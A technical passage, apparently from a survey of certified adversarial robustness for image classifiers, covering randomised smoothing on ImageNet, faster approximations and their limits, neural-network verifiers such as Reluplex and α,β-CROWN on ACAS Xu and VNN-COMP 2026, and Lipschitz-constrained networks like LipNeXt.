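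By the same reasoning, even perfect robustness in one norm would guarantee only limited robustness in the other. No single input value can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so complete ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 covers every ℓ2 change up to 0.031, one sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. Conversely, complete ℓ2 robustness at 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 2.3 brightness levels.

*Auto-ART* reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 networks from the ℓ∞ ranking. Subtracting that average gap from an ℓ∞ score of 66% would leave about 43% against an attacker who can choose the norm.

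Training on visible changes also generalises only partly. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on pictures covered by geometric masks, and the networks were then robust to masks with new shapes but not new colours. An engineer who can't predict which kind of change an attacker will use must train for several kinds at once or accept that the published score applies to only one.

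## Randomised smoothing on ImageNet, its guarantee and its cost

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. It classifies a picture by taking a vote over the network's answers on noisy copies of it. Because the vote needs only those answers, the method works with any network. The larger the majority, the further an attacker must move the picture to change the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the exact relation between the majority and this distance in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet pictures.

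### The vote and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when random noise η changes the picture:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\left[f(x+\eta)=c\right],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise changes every number in the picture independently, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses class A with probability at least p, and p is more than one half. Then g returns A for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

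$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

As in the bound for the spheres, Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 1.16. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the remaining 1% all goes to a single rival class.

The noise is much longer than the changes it protects against. In an image of 150,528 numbers, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × 388, or 194. The experiments on noise and attacks showed that noise up to ten times as long as the shortest attack rarely crosses a network's boundary. Here the noise is more than 150 times as long as the certified change of 1.16, so it crosses a flat boundary at that distance often enough that the correct class loses a measurable 1% of the votes.

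If the boundary is completely flat, R equals the distance to it, and the vote always agrees with the base classifier. Smoothing helps when errors lie in small pockets close to the picture. An attacker can steer a picture into such a pocket, but few noisy copies land there, so the pocket hardly affects the vote.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

If an attacker moves the picture from x to x + δ, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by δ. The proof has to show how far the share of votes for A could then fall when we know nothing about f except p.

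Cohen and colleagues treat this as a problem in hypothesis testing. A tester receives one noisy picture z and must decide whether it came from the cloud around x or the cloud around x + δ. The tester answers "x" whenever f labels z as A. If z came from the cloud around x, the tester is right with probability p. The share of votes that A keeps after the attack is the probability that the tester wrongly answers "x" when z came from the cloud around x + δ.

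The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the rule that makes this second probability as small as possible. The tester should answer "x" where the density of the first cloud is highest relative to that of the second. For two normal clouds of equal width, the logarithm of this ratio is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2-2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)}{2\sigma^2},$$

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. The other 150,527 directions have no effect, which is why the dimension doesn't appear in the formula for R.

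This flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the attack moves the cloud towards it by the length of δ. Class A therefore keeps at least a share of

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. With p = 99% and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the share to 91% at worst, and a change of length 1 to 63%. The share stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

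Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network than the vote provides. For any change longer than this radius, there is a base classifier with the same p whose vote the change would flip.

### From counted votes to a certificate

The exact value of p cannot be computed for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. They then draw N fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class, k. Using the same copies for both steps would bias the estimate upwards, because the class was chosen for doing well on those copies.

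The Clopper–Pearson method turns the count into a lower bound on p. It finds the value at which k or more votes out of N would occur with a small probability α, here 0.001:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}=\alpha.$$

If the true p were any lower, a count this high would be even less likely, so the bound exceeds the true p in at most 0.1% of runs. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

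When all N copies agree, the sum has only one term, pᴺ, so the lower bound is α^(1/N). The table shows the results for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Votes for the class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 99.08% | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 99,900 | 99.87% | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Using a hundred times as many copies raises the largest possible radius by only 55%. A radius of 2.5 would require about 24 million unanimous votes. In practice, the defender has to use stronger noise to certify larger changes, which hides more of the picture.

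### The first results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed versions of ResNet50 on 500 ImageNet pictures. They trained a separate network for each noise level.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 (as printed) | 19% | 57% (as printed) |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

The printed σ for radius 2.0 must be a mistake, because 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.91. The 19% figure probably comes from the network with σ = 1.0.

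A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full brightness range, or 1,000 values by eight levels each. Increasing σ from 0.25 to 1.0 raises the largest possible radius from 0.95 to 3.81, but the added noise lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

The base classifier has to recognise objects through this noise, and ordinary networks can't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, smoothing a network that hadn't been trained on noisy pictures gave a certified correct answer for only 0.4% of pictures, even at radius zero. With that training, the figure was 56.5%. Training on noise had failed as a defence for ordinary networks, but here it only has to make the vote reliable, and the theorem then guarantees the robustness.

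Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor of the time, so certifying all 50,000 pictures in the usual test set would take 64 days. A prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can increase abstentions by moving a picture to where the vote is nearly tied, even inside the certified radius.

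### Removing the noise before the vote

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because f can be any function, including this combination. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an existing diffusion model could do the denoising, so neither the denoiser nor the classifier needed new training.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the denoising method. A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in images at many noise levels. The program selects the level that matches σ, scales the noisy image accordingly, and subtracts the estimated noise in a single step. The usual many small steps would be slower and would accumulate errors.

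Denoising the input before classifying it resembles the purifiers that attackers defeated with better gradients, but the certificate doesn't depend on gradients being hard to find. A poor denoiser makes the vote less decisive and shrinks the certified radius, but the guarantee remains valid.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports ImageNet results for both approaches with σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, a ResNet50 trained on noise had a certified accuracy of 47.6%, and a diffusion denoiser followed by a large vision transformer had 51.6%. At radius 0.75, the figures were 41.1% and 48.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the transformer is a stronger classifier and its certificates used 10,000 samples instead of 2,000. Results at a single noise level also don't show the best either approach can reach at each radius, since weaker noise works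 better at small radii.

Hedayatnia and colleagues later improved on diffusion denoising after noticing that any error in the estimated noise remains in the cleaned image, multiplied by σ. They searched for the noise that left the most harmful errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They reported the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet to date.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, chose a different noise level σ for each picture. Doing this naively could invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem assumes that σ stays the same, and an attacker might alter the picture so that the system selects another σ. Their system therefore holds two votes. The first selects σ and certifies a radius within which this choice can't change, and the second classifies the picture with that σ and certifies a radius for the classification. The final radius is the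 smaller of the two, and the votes' probabilities of error add up.

The two votes add about 60% to the computation needed for inference. Sun and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These appear to be relative gains, so an 8.6% gain would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to about 43%.

### Why certificates shrink in other norms

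Changing each of n numbers by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√n, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√n. On ImageNet, the radius of 1.91 from 100,000 unanimous votes covers changes up to 1.91/388, or about 1.25 brightness levels, which is less than a third of the usual budget of four levels. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the same radius would cover 8.8 levels.

For norms between these two, defined by ‖δ‖_q = (Σ|δᵢ|^q)^{1/q} with q of at least 2, Gaussian smoothing certifies a radius of

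$$r_q=\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{n^{1/2-1/q}}.$$

For q = 2, the exponent is zero and the dimension has no effect. As q increases, the exponent approaches one half, which gives the factor of √n for the ℓ∞ norm.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether a different kind of noise could avoid this loss. They considered noise that changes each number independently, according to the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. If the remaining votes all go to one rival, no such noise can certify more than

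$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p)}\;n^{1/2-1/q}}.$$

The bound falls with dimension at the same rate as the Gaussian certificate. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99% on ImageNet, it allows at most 2.3 brightness levels in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 0.76 for Gaussian noise.

To prove this, Kumar and colleagues consider a classifier that uses only the sum of the n numbers in a picture. The noise changes each number independently, and these changes mostly cancel, so the sum moves by about σ√n. Its distribution approaches a normal one whatever noise distribution the defender chose. An attacker who adds ε to every number moves the sum by εn, so an ε on the order of σ/√n is enough to change the vote.

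Some kinds of noise do much worse. If the noise for each number is spread evenly between −b and b, the noisy copies fill a cube. Changing every number in the picture by a tenth of a brightness level shifts this cube. With σ = 0.5 and 150,528 numbers, the old and new cubes share only about one part in 10¹⁵ of their volume, so the vote around the original picture gives almost no information about the vote around the altered one. Even if the vote is unanimous, the certified ℓ∞ radius is less than 0.003 of a brightness level.

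These results limit certificates that use only the probabilities of the leading classes, because each certificate must hold for every classifier with the same probabilities. A particular smoothed network could be much more robust than its certificate shows. The theorems also do not apply to certificates that use more information about the network, to noise outside the families studied, or to the deterministic certificates in the next section, which use no noise.

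They also assume a fixed σ, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image is shrunk from 224 to 56 pixels square by averaging blocks of four by four pixels, each average combines 16 independent noise values, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. Noise with σ = 2 on the large image therefore becomes noise with σ = 0.5 on the small one. The certified ℓ2 radius is four times as large on the large image, which cancels the fourfold increase in √n, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to weaken the ℓ∞ certificate if the defender increases σ in proportion.

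### Reducing the number of samples

Several methods reduce the number of samples needed without weakening the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) describes some that use fewer samples on easy inputs and others that reuse results from a closely related classifier. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an approximate formula for how much the radius shrinks with fewer samples, which helps an engineer choose the sample size in advance.

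Better statistics can also reduce the running time. One method in the comparison by Lin and colleagues uses confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often the program checks them, so the program can stop as soon as it has enough votes. This cut the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy. That is still far too slow for a camera or an online service. Two proposals from 2026 cut the time much further by replacing most of the noisy copies with a quicker estimate.

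### One forward pass and an average guarantee

ProxC, a method from Zargarbashi and colleagues, adds noise to the picture once, runs the network once, and accepts the label if the network scores that label above a threshold. The guarantee depends on how the engineer sets the threshold, because a high score on one noisy copy proves nothing about an individual picture.

To set the threshold, the engineer collects a few hundred ordinary, unlabelled pictures of the kind the system will receive and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. If a picture is certified at radius r, no attack within r can change its label, so approving it is not an error. The engineer then adds noise once to each picture and chooses the lowest threshold that approves few enough of the uncertified pictures.

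The limit has to be stricter than the final error rate, because an attack can also raise the chance of approval. The formula for shifted normal clouds bounds this effect. To keep errors below a share α of all inputs under attack, the engineer must keep them below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

on ordinary pictures. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, this is 2.7%, so the threshold may approve at most 12 uncertified pictures out of 500 after a small correction for the sample size. At r = 0.5 the limit is 0.41%, which allows only one. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, and the engineer would need more than 1,200 pictures to approve anything at all. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500.

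The table gives their main ImageNet results for ResNet50 at a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Guarantee | Pictures certified | Certified and correct | Measured error rate | Passes for the certificate | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | For each input | 70.06% | 56.08% | Not applicable | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | On average | 56.11% | 48.53% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
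| ProxC, with smoothing for rejected pictures | On average | 72.35% | Not given | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

The certificate alone takes 1,950 times fewer passes, but the system still needs 50 noisy copies to choose the label, so the whole procedure takes only 39 times fewer (51 instead of 2,000). At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, this would reduce the time from about 2.2 seconds to about 0.06 seconds. Another variant uses the same noisy copy for the label and the approval, so it needs only one pass, but the label then depends on a single draw of noise.

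The number of passes the combined method needs depends on how many pictures ProxC rejects. The figure of 779 is based on a rejection rate of 39.9%. The 56.11% in the row above implies a rate of 43.9%, which would mean about 857 passes for the certificate.

The radius in the table, 0.14, is very small. A change of that length, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, alters each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. At radius 0.5, ProxC's certified accuracy falls to 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for smoothing, and the combined method needs 1,512 passes. At 0.75, ProxC certifies nothing. Using more computation for the initial calibration helps. With 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture, the version with a diffusion denoiser reached 42.1% at radius 0.5 and 35.1% at 0.75, with no extra computation per new input.

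Smoothing's guarantee is pointwise, which means that the 0.1% chance of a false certificate applies to each picture separately. The error comes from an unlucky draw of fresh noise, so an attacker can't find pictures for which it is more likely. ProxC's guarantee is instead marginal, which means that it holds on average over many inputs. ProxC will approve a label changed by an attack for at most 5% of them, but those errors may be concentrated on particular pictures.

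Suppose a service receives a million pictures and an attacker alters ten of them. If the attacker picks ten on which ProxC tends to be wrong, all ten attacks could succeed while the average error rate stays at 0.001% and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against a few attacks on chosen pictures, though it protects well against a large number of attacks on random ones.

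ProxC's measured errors varied by class. In the 100 ImageNet classes with the fewest errors, it made none at radius 0.12, while in the worst 100 the rate was 4.3%. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were errors, compared with 6% overall. An error here is any approved picture that smoothing couldn't certify, so an attacker might not be able to change its label.

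The average also covers the choice of calibration images, so the error rate for a single set can exceed the limit. This happened once on ImageNet, with an error rate of 5.79% at radius zero. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC for uses that can tolerate such errors, like auditing large datasets or monitoring a system's robustness.

### A linear approximation instead of noisy copies

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, published by Lin and colleagues in April 2026, keeps the formula for the radius but estimates the vote without running the network on noisy copies. The largest speedup they report is 494-fold, for SqueezeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10. It was measured on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, where the time per picture fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds. The speedup was smaller on a data-centre processor, where the time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from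 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

The method runs the network once on the unaltered picture and computes how its last hidden layer would respond to a very small change in each input number. It then assumes that this response is linear:

$$\phi(x+\eta)\approx\phi(x)+J\eta,$$

where φ is the output of the last hidden layer and J is the matrix of its derivatives. Under this assumption, the method can calculate an approximate normal distribution for the class scores directly, including some allowance for uncertainty in the final layer's weights.

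Another approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws up to 100,000 samples from it, which takes little compute because each sample contains only one number per class. It counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count, and substitutes the result for p in σΦ⁻¹(p).

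Lin and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that this preserves formal guarantees. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound on the probability that the real network outputs class A under noise. The Clopper–Pearson bound in the new method covers only the sampling error for the Dirichlet distribution. Drawing more samples brings the estimate closer to that distribution's probability of class A, which may differ from the network's.

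Their error analysis covers only the conversion from the normal to the Dirichlet distribution. It shows that the two distributions are close when the class scores vary little, up to a constant that the program neither calculates nor subtracts from p. It doesn't bound the error of the linear step. That step is accurate only for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet.

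The linear step can fail, for example, on a network that labels everything within a distance of 1 from a picture as "cat" and everything beyond it as "dog", with scores that are flat near the picture. The derivatives there are zero, so the linear approximation predicts that noise has no effect and that nearly every vote will be for "cat". The method could then certify a radius of about 1.9. But practically every noisy copy lies far beyond the boundary, where the network labels it "dog", and an attack of length just over 1 changes the network's own answer.

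The published results suggest that something similar happens with real networks. For a network trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 67.0% on ImageNet at radius zero, while real noisy copies gave 0.4%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 85.4% and 8.4%. They don't say that both figures in each pair came from the same network, but they describe the same kind of ordinary training for both. If the networks are the same, the vote returns the correct class for very few of the pictures that the new method certifies.

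The certificates can't apply to the unsmoothed network either. The new method certifies 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, but the ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 0% against attacks of that length.

Noise training slightly lowered the new method's certified accuracy, although it should have raised it by making the real vote much more reliable. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a wider spread of class scores, which makes their approximation less accurate.

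A sound version of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing would need a proven limit on the error of both approximations for noise of this size, and would have to subtract that error from p before calculating the radius. An engineer could instead use the fast estimate as the score in ProxC and calibrate it against real smoothing certificates, which would give a guarantee that holds on average. The published method only estimates the radius, so anyone who needs a guarantee for a particular picture still has to run the network on noisy copies.

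## Networks with deterministic certificates

Randomised smoothing uses only a network's predictions. A proof that also uses the network's weights needs no random noise, so it avoids the small probability that a smoothing certificate is wrong. One such proof bounds the values the output can take within the attacker's budget. Another limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

### Bounding the output with intervals

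A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how output bounds work and where they fail. Its hidden units are of the most common kind, ReLUs, which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. The network computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad f=h_1-h_2+0.3,$$

and chooses class A if f is positive and class B otherwise. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.1.

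Interval arithmetic follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The first input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1, so each hidden unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The output is then at least 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. Since the range includes negative values, the method can't certify the input.

The input is in fact safe. Both totals stay positive for every perturbation within the budget, so the ReLUs change nothing and x₁ cancels out, leaving f = 0.3 − 2x₂. The true range of f is 0.1 to 0.5. The interval method went wrong by combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which would require x₁ to be 0.9 and 1.1 at the same time.

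A network that computed 0.3 − 2x₂ directly would give the same answers here, and its intervals would be exact. The slack therefore depends on how a network arranges its calculation, which training can influence. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks to keep the worst loss allowed by the intervals low. This training made the bounds tight, and the networks set records for certified accuracy on three small-image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

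### Tighter bounds and exact answers

Other methods keep a formula for each hidden unit instead of two numbers. In the example, they record that h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and h₂ equals x₁ + x₂, so x₁ cancels and the lower bound is exactly 0.1.

Such formulas are no longer exact when a ReLU's total z could have either sign. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

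$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The program can adjust α for each unit to get the best final bound.

Suppose z lies between −1 and 1 and the output is ReLU(2z) − ReLU(z) + 0.3. The true minimum is 0.3. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.7, and the straight lines give −0.2 at best, so neither can certify the input. A program can prove that the output is positive by splitting the problem at z = 0. If z ≤ 0, both ReLUs give 0 and the output is 0.3. If z ≥ 0, the output is z + 0.3, which is at least 0.3.

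Exact verifiers repeat this splitting until they prove every case or find an input that breaks the property. A network with n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly for every network would also solve many other hard problems quickly.

One of these is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". A network can encode the puzzle with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more ReLUs per variable can detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Proving that no input of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

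This hardness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 100 networks built from such puzzles. Four programs solved all 100 within the time limit, although the largest puzzles had 100 variables and so about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

### The aircraft-collision networks

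Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

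Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover every possible input. A verifier can check a whole region of inputs at once, such as every encounter in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that, in all such encounters, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a fixed threshold.

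Reluplex starts from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem only on units it has repaired repeatedly. It proved the threshold property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The successful proofs averaged 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, whereas 300 ReLUs allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

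Reluplex also found an input for which the network gave the wrong advice. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict", but for this input it did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had seen in simulations.

Proofs become much slower as the budget grows, because more ReLU inputs can have either sign. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no ℓ∞ change up to 0.01 alters the advice. It took 221 seconds for changes up to 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for changes up to 0.1.

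In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 tasks, which appear to check the threshold property that had taken Reluplex hours. Part of this speedup comes from faster hardware, since PyRAT ran on a graphics processor.

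The small number of inputs also helps, because a verifier can split the input region. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller regions, but doing the same for a CIFAR-10 picture would produce about 10⁹²⁵. Verifiers therefore usually split on the ReLUs instead for pictures.

### The largest networks verified

The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the cases those bounds leave unresolved. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

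| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Two networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, so the inputs to most of the network's ReLUs cannot change sign. The 18 selected properties are also weak evidence of how often VGG16 is robust at the usual ImageNet perturbation size. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound, and the organisers of that test had removed the easy images.

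Verifiers can also contain mistakes. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, far more than the winner, but it received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformer test is unlikely to expose a false proof because almost none of its images have known adversarial examples. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of networks built to hide adversarial examples from the usual attacks.

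### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Exact verification is most useful on networks trained to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image networks whose training combined interval bounds with ordinary attacks. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Width | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
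|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the standard one, but the difference could come from the verifier. If every undecided picture were safe, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The 2,994 undecided pictures across the six networks also took up most of the computing time, nearly 35 days at 1,000 seconds each.

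Deterministic certificates come with a large loss of accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. The better network at this budget misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered pictures. Its certified accuracy is 35.49%, less than half the 73.71% accuracy of the best adversarially trained network under attack.

### A limit on how fast the output can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Suppose a network with two classes computes a single score f(x) and chooses the class by its sign. To change the answer, an attacker must move the score by at least |f(x)|. A change δ moves it by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer is certain to stay the same as long as

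$$\|\delta\|<\frac{|f(x)|}{L}.$$

With more than two classes, what matters is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the whole list of scores changes by an ℓ2 length of r, the gap narrows most when the top score falls by r/√2 and its rival rises by r/√2, a total of √2·r. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of this kind, give the resulting certificate for ℓ2 changes:

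$$R=\frac{F_{\text{highest}}-F_{\text{second}}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49.

The network already computes these scores to choose a label, so one forward pass gives both the answer and its radius, whereas smoothing usually takes 100,000 passes. But the radius shows only that the label is stable, and a confidently wrong answer can have a large radius.

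### Why multiplying the layers' limits usually fails

It is hard to find a small L that is valid. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is always a valid L. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never increases the difference between two inputs.

In the network with two hidden units, each of the two weight layers has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so their product is 2. Dividing the output at (1, 0), which is 0.3, by 2 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.15, exactly the distance to the boundary at x₂ = 0.15. The largest change in the earlier example moved both inputs by 0.1, an ℓ2 length of about 0.141, so this certificate covers all the changes in that example that interval arithmetic could not certify.

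The product works well here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. Suppose instead that one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the product is more than a million while the true constant is still 1, and the certified radius would be about a million times too small.

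The mismatch disappears if every layer preserves length. Matrices that do this are called orthogonal, and they only rotate or reflect their input. Each has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them.

Keeping every layer's constant at or below 1 isn't enough for a tight bound. If each of 32 layers shrank differences by 10%, the product of the layers' upper bounds would still be 1, but the network's real constant would be about 0.034, making the certificates about 29 times too small.

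Training also has to produce large gaps between the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies L by ten. Designers therefore fix L at 1 and use a loss that penalises small gaps. According to Brau and colleagues, the certificates are correct but close to zero without such a loss.

In principle, fixing L at 1 doesn't restrict where the boundary between two classes can lie. For any boundary, a network could use the distance to it as its score, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input moves, and its certificate would equal the true distance. The practical problem is building and training layers that approximate this score well.

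### How LipNeXt keeps lengths the same

Until recently, most networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones gained little. In January, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) presented *LipNeXt*, a design they scaled to between one and two billion parameters. Its main versions have 32 blocks, each with two square orthogonal matrices. The largest matrices have 5,792 rows and columns, which gives 32 × 2 × 5,792², or about 2.1 billion parameters.

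An ordinary training step adds a correction to each matrix, which usually destroys orthogonality. Earlier designs added a penalty for this, which enforces the property only approximately, or rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix X by a small rotation:

$$X_{\text{new}}=X\exp(A).$$

A is a skew-symmetric matrix (its transpose is −A) computed from the gradient. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so X stays orthogonal.

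Computing the exponential exactly would take a lot of computation, but training steps for large networks are small, so LipNeXt can approximate it. For the smallest steps, it uses I + A + A²/2, where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, approximating a rotation of 0.03 radians this way lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. To stop such errors from building up, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

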